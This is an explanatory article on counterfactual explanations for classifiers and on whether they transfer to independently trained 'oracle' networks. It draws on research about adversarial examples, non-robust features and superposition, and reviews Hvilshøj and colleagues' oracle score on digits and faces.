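# Do counterfactual explanations carry over to independently trained models? Checks with oracle networks

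## Counterfactual explanations and the second network that checks them

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is a slightly changed version of an input to which a trained model gives a different, chosen answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant learns what to change or contest without needing to know how the model works.

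The same kind of explanation exists for images. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) started from a photograph of a face that a network classified as not blond. They produced a similar face that the network classified as blond with high confidence, and a person can see and describe the differences between the two. In both examples the change causes a flip, meaning that the model's answer changes from the original class to the target class.

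A flip means only that the change altered one model's prediction. To check whether the flip also reflects something about loans or hair, researchers often run the changed input through another network that wasn't used to make it. They call this network an oracle.

### How the search works

Training a network means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. For an original input $x$, an explained model $f$ and a target answer $y'$, the counterfactual $x'$ is the solution of

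$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term measures how far the model's answer is from the target. The distance $d(x,x')$ penalises any change from the original. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The procedure solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the answer is close enough to the target. Because this search can get stuck in a poor solution, the procedure runs several times from random starting values and keeps the best result.

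For tables of personal data, Wachter and colleagues suggest a distance that divides the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of how widely its values usually spread), then adds up the results. Summing absolute changes favours solutions that alter only a few features.

The choice of distance matters a good deal. In one test by Wachter and colleagues, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and the search looked for changes that would bring the prediction to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, and with race restricted to its two permitted values, the counterfactual had an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change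 that is large for a grade-point average adds little to the distance. When Wachter and colleagues scaled each change by the feature's spread, the counterfactual for the same student had a grade-point average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

### Why the search goes wrong on images

On photographs, the same search tends to return a much less useful result, an adversarial example. This is an input changed so that a model misclassifies it even though its true class is the same, often by adding noise too faint for people to see. In the blond-hair case, Dombrowski and colleagues show such an image next to the counterfactual. The network classifies the adversarial image as blond with high confidence, but its difference from the original looks like unstructured noise.

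The same formula yields counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, so researchers dispute how the two are related. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest class-changing perturbation of an image "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent, and that one is an explanation if its features mean something to people. An applicant can make sense of an income but not of a single pixel value. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, responds with a thought experiment about a classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong. For an image of a 3 there is still a nearest image that the classifier labels 9, so counterfactuals exist, but nobody can fool the classifier, so adversarial examples do not. Freiesleben concludes that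 an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual need not be, which means that one input can be both.

The argument settles the definitions but doesn't explain why searches on images so rarely find useful counterfactuals. The usual explanation starts from the data manifold, the small region of all possible inputs in which realistic data lie. A grey-scale digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, and almost every combination of their values looks like static. The network is trained only on points on or near the manifold, so its behaviour elsewhere is largely arbitrary. Freiesleben adds that there are few classes and that training images from different classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with a different answer is probably unlike anything in the training data. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. The search follows the gradient, the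 direction in which the target output rises fastest, and with high probability that direction points straight off the manifold. A tiny step along it changes the network's answer without changing anything a person would recognise. Freiesleben thinks tabular data have less of this problem because they have fewer variables and simpler dependencies among them. Freiesleben leaves open the empirical question of whether a better distance measure would solve the problem on images.

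Dombrowski and colleagues change the space of the search instead. They use a generator, a model that produces realistic data, which turns a short code $z$ into an image $g(z)$. Each step moves the code rather than the pixels:

$$z \leftarrow z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_t(g(z))}{\partial z}$$

Here $f_t$ is the explained model's output for the target class and $\lambda$ is now the step size. If the generator is well trained, every image along the way stays close to the manifold, so the flip has to come from a visible change. However, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that classifiers also have spurious local bumps and dips along the manifold, which a search can exploit even when the images are realistic.

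Even a visible, sensible-looking change can rest on the wrong feature. Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a task of telling circles from squares, with training data in which every circle is twice as large as the squares. A network can then classify this data perfectly by size alone. Size is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Counterfactuals would reveal the shortcut by showing squares growing and circles shrinking. By Freiesleben's criterion, an enlarged square that the network labels a circle is misclassified, just like a noisy image, although it is far more informative. Misclassification therefore covers two different faults, a quirk of one network and an irrelevant regularity in the training data. A second network can help tell them apart, depending on how it was trained.

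### The model or the data

A person who reads a counterfactual may want to know what this particular model responds to, or what distinguishes the classes in the data. The refused applicant wants to know about the model, because the bank will apply it again, and a change that flips its decision is good advice even if it would flip no other model's. An auditor also wants to know about the particular model. When Wachter and colleagues looked at their law-school network, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white. This is worthless as a guide to academic ability, but it is direct evidence that the network's treatment of those students depended on race.

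A biologist who trains a network to find out which genes matter wants to learn about the genes, whereas a loan applicant needs to know how the lender's model will respond. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both situations, using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features, rather than counterfactuals. One version of the method credits only features that the model uses, and a second spreads credit to features correlated with them. On loan data, applicants who followed the first version lowered their predicted risk of default much more. On gene data from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version recovered more of the true genes. The better version therefore depended on the aim. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable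 Machine Learning*, call the two aims model audit and scientific inference, and blame much of the controversy over explanation methods on confusing them.

Methods for making counterfactuals differ in the same way. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) copies pixel values from images near the target rather than using a generator, on the grounds that a generator adds its own effects and obscures the behaviour of the classifier being inspected. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, leave out the classifier. They take two sets of images, such as images of healthy people and of patients, separate what the sets share from what is specific to each, and swap only the specific part. This avoids a classifier's biases but not biases in the images. If all the patients' scans came from one hospital, the effects of its scanner would be among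 the differences.

Most counterfactuals come from a single classifier, which is weak evidence about the data. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models had low error on the same problem, but their Shapley-style explanations differed, sometimes even in how they ranked the features by importance. A second network is a useful check because other accurate networks should be much more likely to respond to a change in a feature that really separates the classes than to an accident of the first network's weights. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) based their oracle test on the assumption that tiny adversarial-like changes are very specific to one model. A counterfactual transfers if it flips the oracle's prediction as well as the explained model's.

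### What "oracle" means

Despite the name, an oracle in this sense is an ordinary classifier with errors and blind spots. Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that their score may reflect the oracle more than the explained model, and that an attack on one network may also work on the other. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe their oracle as a "cheap though not perfect proxy" for human judgement. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-oracle" instead and acknowledges that a biased evaluator can distort the conclusions.

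In research on graphs, such as molecules or social networks, "oracle" means the model being explained rather than a second network that checks the explanation. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) writes the condition for a counterfactual as $\Phi(x)\neq\Phi(x')$ and calls $\Phi$ the oracle. A graph counterfactual that changes this oracle's prediction has therefore not been checked by another model.

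### Five ways for an oracle to differ

The causes that a transfer can rule out depend on how the oracle differs from the explained model. The smallest difference is in the random starting weights, which lead two training runs with the same design and data to somewhat different networks. If a counterfactual flips the predictions of both, the flip is unlikely to be an accident of one run. It could still come from the shared design or data, including chance patterns in the training sample and any shortcut.

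Training on slightly different data, such as a fresh sample from the same population or the old table with some rows removed, also tests those chance patterns. A lender faces this change when it retrains its model after advising applicants. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) prepares for it by training a generator on the degree of agreement within a group of models, so that its counterfactuals hold across the group. Because those models help make the counterfactuals, an independent check needs a network from outside the group.

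An oracle with a different architecture (arrangement of layers and connections) can rule out effects peculiar to one design. Väth and colleagues use a committee of other classifiers, all trained on the same photographs as the explained model. *iFlip* (2026) applies the idea to text. It generates counterfactuals for classifiers based on the language model BERT and evaluates them on classifiers based on RoBERTa. RoBERTa keeps most of BERT's design and differs mainly in its training, so this is a milder test of a change in architecture than it may appear. Changing the architecture also doesn't protect against a shortcut in shared training data. In the example of large circles and small squares, models of any design can learn to use size instead of shape.

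Bender and colleagues (2025) use a distilled copy, a new network that starts from different random weights and learns to imitate the explained model's outputs. If the copy fails to reproduce a flip, the flip probably depended on the explained model's particular weights. Because the copy learns from the explained model, it may also pick up that model's mistakes and shortcuts. Agreement is therefore evidence that the counterfactual follows the explained model's general behaviour, but it gives little information about the data. Bender and colleagues count it as a measure of fidelity to the explained model.

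Only cleaner training data can separate a shortcut from the feature the task is about. An oracle trained on data that include large squares and small circles should not classify an enlarged square as a circle. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) use an oracle trained on a more representative dataset. They concede that this suits experiments better than practice, since anyone with such data should train the model itself on them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) likewise trains its oracle on an extended dataset without the artificial correlation that misled the explained model. When a counterfactual does not flip such an oracle's prediction, the cause may equally be a shortcut or a quirk of the explained model's weights, because the oracle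 differs in its training run as well as its data. Another oracle trained on the original, flawed data would help to distinguish the two, because its prediction should usually flip if the cause is a shortcut but not if it is a quirk.

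## Why a change that flips one network may or may not flip another

Two networks can give the same answer on every realistic input and still disagree about a counterfactual. A made-up example with two input features shows why. All the data lie on the line $x_2=0$, and the class is positive where $x_1$ is above zero and negative where it is below. Three networks, each simple enough to write as one formula, have learned the task:

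$$f = x_1+3x_2,\qquad g = x_1-2x_2,\qquad h = x_1+2x_2$$

Each network predicts the positive class when its output is above zero. In the data, $x_2$ is always zero, so all three outputs equal $x_1$. All three networks classify every example correctly, and no test on real data can distinguish them.

### One step, three answers

Let $f$ be the explained model and $(-1,0)$ the input, which all three networks correctly classify as negative. A search for the nearest positive point follows the gradient of $f$, $(1,3)$, and reaches the boundary after a step of $(0.1, 0.3)$, which is about 0.32 long. The search leaves the data line because the boundary is farther away along that line, at a distance of 1. A step twice as long ends at $(-0.8, 0.6)$, well past the boundary.

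| Point | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 0)$, the original | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $(-0.9, 0.3)$, on the boundary of $f$ | 0 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| $(-0.8, 0.6)$, twice the shortest step | 1 | −2 | 0.4 |
| $(1, 0)$, a move along the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change to $(-0.8, 0.6)$ flips $h$ but not $g$, whose output moves away from the target. $x_2$ carries no information about the class, and $h$ flips only because its weight on $x_2$ happens to have the same sign as $f$'s. The change to $(1,0)$, which moves along the data, flips all three networks because no network can classify these data without using $x_1$.

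The same arithmetic covers any oracle of the form $x_1+bx_2$. After $t$ times the shortest step, its output is

$$-1 + t\,\frac{1+3b}{10}$$

The term $1+3b$ is the dot product of the two networks' gradients, which measures how much they point the same way. If $b$ is below −1/3, no step in this direction will flip the oracle, however long it is. The network $h$ flips once $t$ exceeds about 1.4. An oracle that ignores $x_2$ flips only when $x_1$ crosses zero, which takes ten times the shortest step.

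It may seem odd that a trained network should have any weight on a feature that never varies. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, explain where it comes from. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights by multiples of the training inputs. If every input is zero in some direction, the weights in that direction never change and keep their random starting values. For a two-layer network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ of whose directions are off the data, Melamed and colleagues prove that the off-data part of the gradient is very likely at least

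$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where $k$ of the network's $m$ neurons are active. With half the neurons active and four-fifths of the directions off the data, this is about 0.45, whatever the size of the network. Under stronger assumptions, including far more off-data directions than neurons, they also prove that a small off-data step changes the answer. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones during training, makes the network less sensitive in these directions.

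The proof requires data that lie exactly on a flat subspace and a network in which only the first layer is trained. Real images nearly satisfy the assumption about the data. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 3,072 values, but 216 directions account for 95% of the variance.

A second training run starts from different random weights, and two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A quirk of this kind should therefore have little effect on an independently trained oracle. The networks $g$ and $h$ can show such strong opposition and agreement because their example has only two dimensions. An oracle that started from the same random weights as the explained model would tend to confirm the quirk, because it would keep the same initial values that training left unchanged.

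### Stopping just past the boundary

A flip can fail to transfer even when the change is to the only feature that matters. Suppose the training data have a gap, with no points between $x_1=-0.1$ and $x_1=0.1$. A retrained network could put its boundary at $x_1=0.05$ instead of zero and still classify all the data correctly. A counterfactual search that penalises distance stops as soon as it has flipped $f$, perhaps at $(0.01, 0)$. The retrained network still puts that point in the negative class. This is the usual worry about lenders who retrain their models after advising applicants.

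The oracle's label is the same in both failures, but its output can distinguish them. When the boundary has only shifted, the retrained network's output rises from −1.05 to −0.04, just short of 0, where the label flips. The output of $g$ falls. A slightly larger change in the same direction would flip the retrained network but push $g$ further from flipping.

### Complete transfer of the wrong feature

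Now suppose $x_1$ is a shortcut. In the earlier example, every circle in the training data was larger than every square, so let $x_1$ be size and let a further coordinate $x_3$ be shape. Enlarging a square from $x_1=-1$ to $x_1=1$ flips $f$, $g$ and $h$ to "circle", although the object is still a square. The change transfers fully, and size does separate the classes in the data, but it is the wrong feature for the task.

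A fourth network that computes $x_3$ alone would also be right on all the training data, and it would not flip. That result would be correct, but it would not mean that only $f$ relies on size. When two features predict the label equally well, accurate networks may rely on different ones, and changing one feature may not flip a network that uses the other.

### How often adversarial examples transfer

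Most evidence about transfer comes from research on adversarial examples, where an attacker may want to fool a network without access to it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) expected the smallest changes that fool a network to arise by chance in a single training run. They split the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST into two halves. They trained one network on the first half, a second network with different layer sizes on the same half, and a third network with the first one's design on the other half. Then they searched for the smallest changes to test images that fooled the first network.

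The network with different layer sizes misclassified 26.2% of the changed images and the network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with about 2% of unchanged images. When Szegedy and colleagues made the same changes roughly two-thirds larger, the figures rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on under 3% of images. Most of the minimal changes therefore pointed in a direction that also mattered to the other networks, but were too small to cross those networks' decision boundaries. Across all pairs of networks, the enlarged changes fooled the second network 96–98% of the time when the two had shared their training images and 22–50% of the time when they had not.

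These networks behave like $h$ in the example, which flips at 1.4 times the shortest step, and not like an oracle that ignores $x_2$ and needs ten times that step. This shows that the networks share a sensitivity, but not whether the shared direction has anything to do with digits.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, repeated the test with five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took 100 images that all five classified correctly and changed them to fool one network. When the changes averaged 1 to 2 units on the 0–255 pixel scale, the other networks still classified 84–100% of the images correctly. After changes of about 23 units, these networks classified 5–39% correctly, compared with 67–86% after random noise of the same size.

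These figures count any wrong answer as a success, whereas a counterfactual has a target class. When Liu and colleagues instead aimed each image at a chosen class unrelated to the true one, another network gave that class in only 0–4% of cases, and larger changes did not help. When the changes were made to fool four networks at once, a fifth gave the target class in 11–46% of cases. With only two classes, any wrong answer is the target, so transfer rates from two-class tasks are hard to compare with those from thousand-class tasks.

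Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, which fits the failure of tiny steps to transfer. For one image that they mapped in detail, however, the boundaries around the correct class lay close together, which fits the success of long steps. Inside its region of correct answers, VGG-16 had a small hole that no other network had, and a change that lands in such a hole cannot transfer. Real boundaries can also be irregular. Along one direction, another network went from right to wrong and back several times as the change grew. Lengthening a failed counterfactual can therefore help diagnose why it failed, but it won't reliably make it transfer.

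### Patterns that networks use and people don't see

Why should independently trained networks share these sensitivities at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial changes alter real features of the data. They define a feature as any function $\varphi$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,\varphi(x)]$ is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small perturbation $\delta$ of each input:

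$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a change too small for people to notice can make it predict the wrong one. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these features along with ones people recognize, such as ears and tails. Two networks trained on the same kind of data are likely to learn similar non-robust features. If they do, a change that makes those features predict the wrong label will fool both networks.

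To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every image looks mislabelled. For each image, they chose another class as the target, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and labelled the image with it. They then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. They chose the targets at random in one version and gave all images of a class the same wrong label in the other.

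| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because everything a person can see in those images points to the wrong class. A network that learned from this visible content would misclassify nearly every ordinary test image. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new network reached 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in unperturbed photographs.

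Running the same procedure on the two-feature example shows how demanding this test is. The perturbed points are $(-0.8, 0.6)$, labelled positive, and $(0.8, -0.6)$, labelled negative. A new network can separate them by $x_2$, which is useless on ordinary data because it is always zero, or by the reverse of $x_1$, which always gives the wrong label there. If the perturbations had worked only the way $f$'s does in this example, they could not have produced the 43.7%.

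Ilyas and colleagues connected the result to transfer by training five architectures on the fixed-label set. The better an architecture learned from the perturbations, the more often adversarial examples made using the original network fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Their explanation predicts this correlation, though five architectures provide only modest evidence for it.

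### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The journal *Distill* published several replies together with the original team's answers. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations carried faint traces of ordinary visible features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label set, so some leakage had occurred. It reached only 6.8% after training on the fixed-label set, which is worse than guessing. The objection therefore weakens the larger of the two CIFAR-10 figures but not the 43.7%.

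Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one formally counts as useful and non-robust. The network $f=x_1+3x_2$ is such a mixture, and its fragility comes entirely from the useless part. The original team accepted that this is a flaw in the definition, but replied that such a mixture would have failed the fixed-label experiment, for the reason given above.

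Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that real networks also have perturbations that change one network's prediction but not those of others. He trained a network on CIFAR-10, and ten more of the same design from new random starts. He then searched for perturbations that made the first network predict a target class while the other ten still predicted the original one. The search succeeded on about 99% of images or more. He then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network that he had not used in the search.

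Under two ways of limiting the size of the change, ordinary adversarial perturbations made the new network predict the same target class in 52.1% and 82.5% of cases. Nakkiran's perturbations did so in 0.8% and 1.7%. They also failed the relabelling test, and a network trained on them classified 2.5% and 2.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% and 33.2% for ordinary perturbations in the same set-up. The network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, as expected from the two-feature example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) later named such cases "adversarial bugs" and described them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

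In Nakkiran's account, an ordinary gradient step has one part along the data, which carries features of the target class, and one part off the data, which is close to random. Pushing an image of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer, because planes appear against skies, and may also add noise that affects only one network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that both kinds of perturbation exist and said they had never meant to rule out bugs. They regarded the new result as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

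Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, let it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace argues that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, so the relabelling experiment is an indirect way of copying one network into another.

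Engstrom and colleagues answered that a copy can do well on real images only if what it copied is useful there. They also pointed out that networks learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's images, which were labelled in the same way. They seem right about the features, but Wallace's result still matters to anyone who would check counterfactuals by relabelling, because the new network learns from the explained model's own outputs and so can't provide independent evidence.

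If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a counterfactual that transfers may reflect real patterns in the data and still look like noise. They conclude that methods that force explanations to look meaningful can hide features the model uses. Searching through a generator, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, produces changes that people can describe but may omit some of those features.

### Many features in few dimensions

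More recent work offers another reason for networks to share sensitivities, and under this one a shared sensitivity need not be evidence for the target class. Inside a network, each layer holds its information as a list of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. Networks often represent more features than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions cannot then all be perpendicular. If feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$ and has direction $v_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

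$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

Interference with a feature is the sum of the contributions from other features that overlap with it. This sum stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active. An adversarial perturbation can add a little of many unrelated features whose overlaps all shift the sum in the same direction, so the interference adds up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could recompute the true class after any change. They represented the classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, predicted from the resulting overlaps which perturbations would be most effective, and compared these with the ones that a gradient search found. The two had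 a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Whether a perturbation transferred depended on how each network had arranged its directions. Rotating the whole arrangement leaves the overlaps as they were, so the same perturbation works on both versions. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data:

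- With independent inputs, each network settled on its own arrangement and 5% of the attacks transferred.
- When inputs became active in pairs, the data fixed part of the arrangement and 33% transferred.
- When inputs became active in a cycle that ran through all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

These attacks all left the true class unchanged, so every flip was an error, yet at 98% an oracle would have confirmed almost all of them. It is as though correlations in the data had given $f$, $g$ and $h$ the same sign on $x_2$. The networks agree because of the data, but the change adds too little real evidence for the target class to make their answer correct.

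How far this carries over to real image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues found that the arrangement of classes in networks trained on CIFAR-10 was similar from one random start to the next, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. When they forced the ten classes through two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16. They present superposition as a sufficient cause of adversarial examples, not a necessary one.

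In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition made the network easier to fool. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed examples with correct labels, reduced the superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a full-sized image network, because nobody can yet set its level of superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that a new network can learn from the perturbations in the relabelling experiment because they are made of overlapping pieces of useful features. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, success in the relabelling experiment is weaker evidence than it appears that a perturbation carries a feature of its target class.

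Two networks can also agree because of how they were trained. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transferred much better than those made on standard ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured how similar networks were in the parts of the input where small changes still fooled them. The similarity was near zero unless both classifiers were adversarially trained, in which case it was consistently positive, even across architectures. Transfer followed the same pattern. If the explained model and the oracle were both adversarially trained, a high transfer rate may partly reflect their shared training method.

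### What a flip of the oracle is evidence for

Nakkiran built perturbations to exploit accidents of one network's weights, and they transferred to an independently trained network less than 2% of the time, which suggests that changes relying on such accidents rarely pass an oracle check. The figure probably understates how often such accidents transfer, because he had already discarded every perturbation that worked on ten similar networks, and an unselected one would sometimes transfer by luck. Ten networks of one design also predicted the response of an eleventh almost perfectly, so once several oracles of the same design agree, another adds little information.

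Transfer does not show that the changed feature carries information about the class. In the example, a change to $x_2$ also flipped $h$, and in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, changes flipped whole populations of networks without altering the true class. Keeping the change on the data manifold rules out the first error, because on the line $x_2=0$ the search can only move $x_1$, and every accurate network must respond if $x_1$ moves far enough.

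A single failure to flip the oracle is weaker evidence than a single success, because a quirk of the original network is only one possible cause. The counterfactual may also have stopped short of the oracle's decision boundary, the oracle may rely on another feature that predicts the label equally well, or the oracle may be wrong. Recording the oracle's output as well as its label, and repeating the test with a somewhat larger change, can reveal whether the counterfactual stopped short.

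Keeping the changed image on the data manifold or moving it towards real training examples doesn't help when a network relies on a shortcut such as size. Changing the square's size can keep it on the manifold just as changing its shape can, and enlarging it moves it towards real training examples of circles.

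## The oracle score on digits and faces

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the oracle score because existing measures of a counterfactual's quality often favoured adversarial examples. One of their illustrations shows two altered versions of a handwritten 7, both meant to become a 9, but only one looks like a 9. The other still looks like a 7, yet it scored about ten times better on a measure that adds up the pixel changes, because turning a 7 into a real 9 means changing many more pixels.

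Measures of realism also had problems. One of them, IM2, uses auto-encoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. It compares two rebuilt versions of the counterfactual, one from an auto-encoder trained on the target class and one from an auto-encoder trained on all classes. IM2 gave an almost completely black image a better score than a legible 8, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to rebuild. Counting how often a method changes the explained model's prediction doesn't separate good counterfactuals from adversarial examples, since a successful adversarial example changes the prediction by definition.

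The oracle score brings in another classifier. For a set $C$ of counterfactuals, an explained model $f$ and an oracle $o$, it is

$$\text{Oracle score}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f(c)=o(c)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two classifiers agree and 0 if they don't. Hvilshøj and colleagues include only counterfactuals that have already changed the explained model's answer. For their assumption that tiny adversarial changes are specific to one model, they cite Liu and colleagues, whose transfer experiments support it for small changes but not for larger ones.

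### Three ways to change an image

To test the score, Hvilshøj and colleagues chose three methods whose changes range from small and unrealistic to large and realistic. The gradient search applies the method of Wachter and colleagues to pixels, using the sum of absolute changes as the distance.

Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype-guided search also follows gradients. It uses an auto-encoder to pull the counterfactual's encoding towards a prototype, a typical encoding for the target class. This should make the results more realistic, but Hvilshøj and colleagues found that in most cases they looked no better than those of the gradient search.

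The third method, from *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021), works only on invertible networks. Such a network turns an image into an internal code without losing any information, so it can also turn a code into an image. It assigns an image to the class whose centre is nearest to the image's code.

The method first averages the codes of all training images that the network assigns to each class. Features that vary within a class, such as the slant of a digit, should largely cancel out, so the difference between two averages should consist mostly of what separates the two classes. The method adds a multiple of this difference to the code of the original image and runs the network backwards:

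$$x' = T^{-1}\bigl(T(x)+\alpha(\bar\mu_q-\bar\mu_p)\bigr)$$

Here $T$ turns an image into its code, and $\bar\mu_p$ and $\bar\mu_q$ are the average codes of the original class and the target class. The value $\alpha_0$ moves the code exactly to the boundary between the classes. The oracle tests used a larger value, $\alpha_0+\tfrac45(1-\alpha_0)$, which moves the code well past the boundary. If the boundary is halfway between the averages, then $\alpha_0=0.5$ and the tests move the code by 0.9 of the distance between them.

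### What the oracle confirmed

The methods had to change images from three datasets, including MNIST, which contains ordinary handwritten digits, and CelebA-HQ, which contains photographs of faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. On CelebA-HQ, the task was to add or remove makeup.

FakeMNIST is an artificial dataset, so the correct counterfactual is known. Hvilshøj and colleagues made it by giving MNIST images new labels at random and marking each label with one white pixel in a column of ten at the top left. The digit carries no information about the label, and fewer than 2% of the pixels matter. A good counterfactual moves the white pixel and leaves the digit unchanged. The invertible-network method does this, and at $\alpha_0$, where two classes are equally likely, the white pixel disappears.

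Hvilshøj and colleagues obtained these oracle scores:

| Method | FakeMNIST | MNIST | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 88.3% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| Prototype-guided search | 55.5% | 37.7% | 32.8% |
| Invertible network | 99.98% | 93.1% | 89.9% |

The invertible-network method scored highest on all three datasets, which is consistent with the visual quality of its images. On MNIST, the gradient search tends to leave disconnected white pixels, and the prototype-guided search tends to blur the digit. The invertible network usually produces a recognisable digit of the target class.

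A larger change doesn't by itself explain a higher score. On MNIST, the measure of total pixel change was 16 for the gradient search, 43 for the prototype-guided search and 99 for the invertible network. The prototype-guided search made changes more than twice as large as the gradient search did, but the oracle confirmed about half as many of them. On FakeMNIST, the invertible network had the highest score with the smallest changes.

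The gradient search did surprisingly well for a method whose results Hvilshøj and colleagues describe as adversarial-like. On faces, it scored 82.8%, only seven points below the invertible network. The score separates the two methods, but anyone who saw only the gradient search's result would probably think it produced good counterfactuals.

### Checking the other labels

Hvilshøj and colleagues also proposed a more detailed measure for data with several labels per image, the label variation score. They train a separate oracle $o_l$ for each label $l$, such as makeup, lipstick or smiling, and compare its output before and after the change:

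$$\text{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\text{JS}\bigl(o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(x')\bigr)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. Adding makeup to a face should produce a high score for makeup and a low one for smiling. A high score for lipstick would also be acceptable, since lipstick is makeup.

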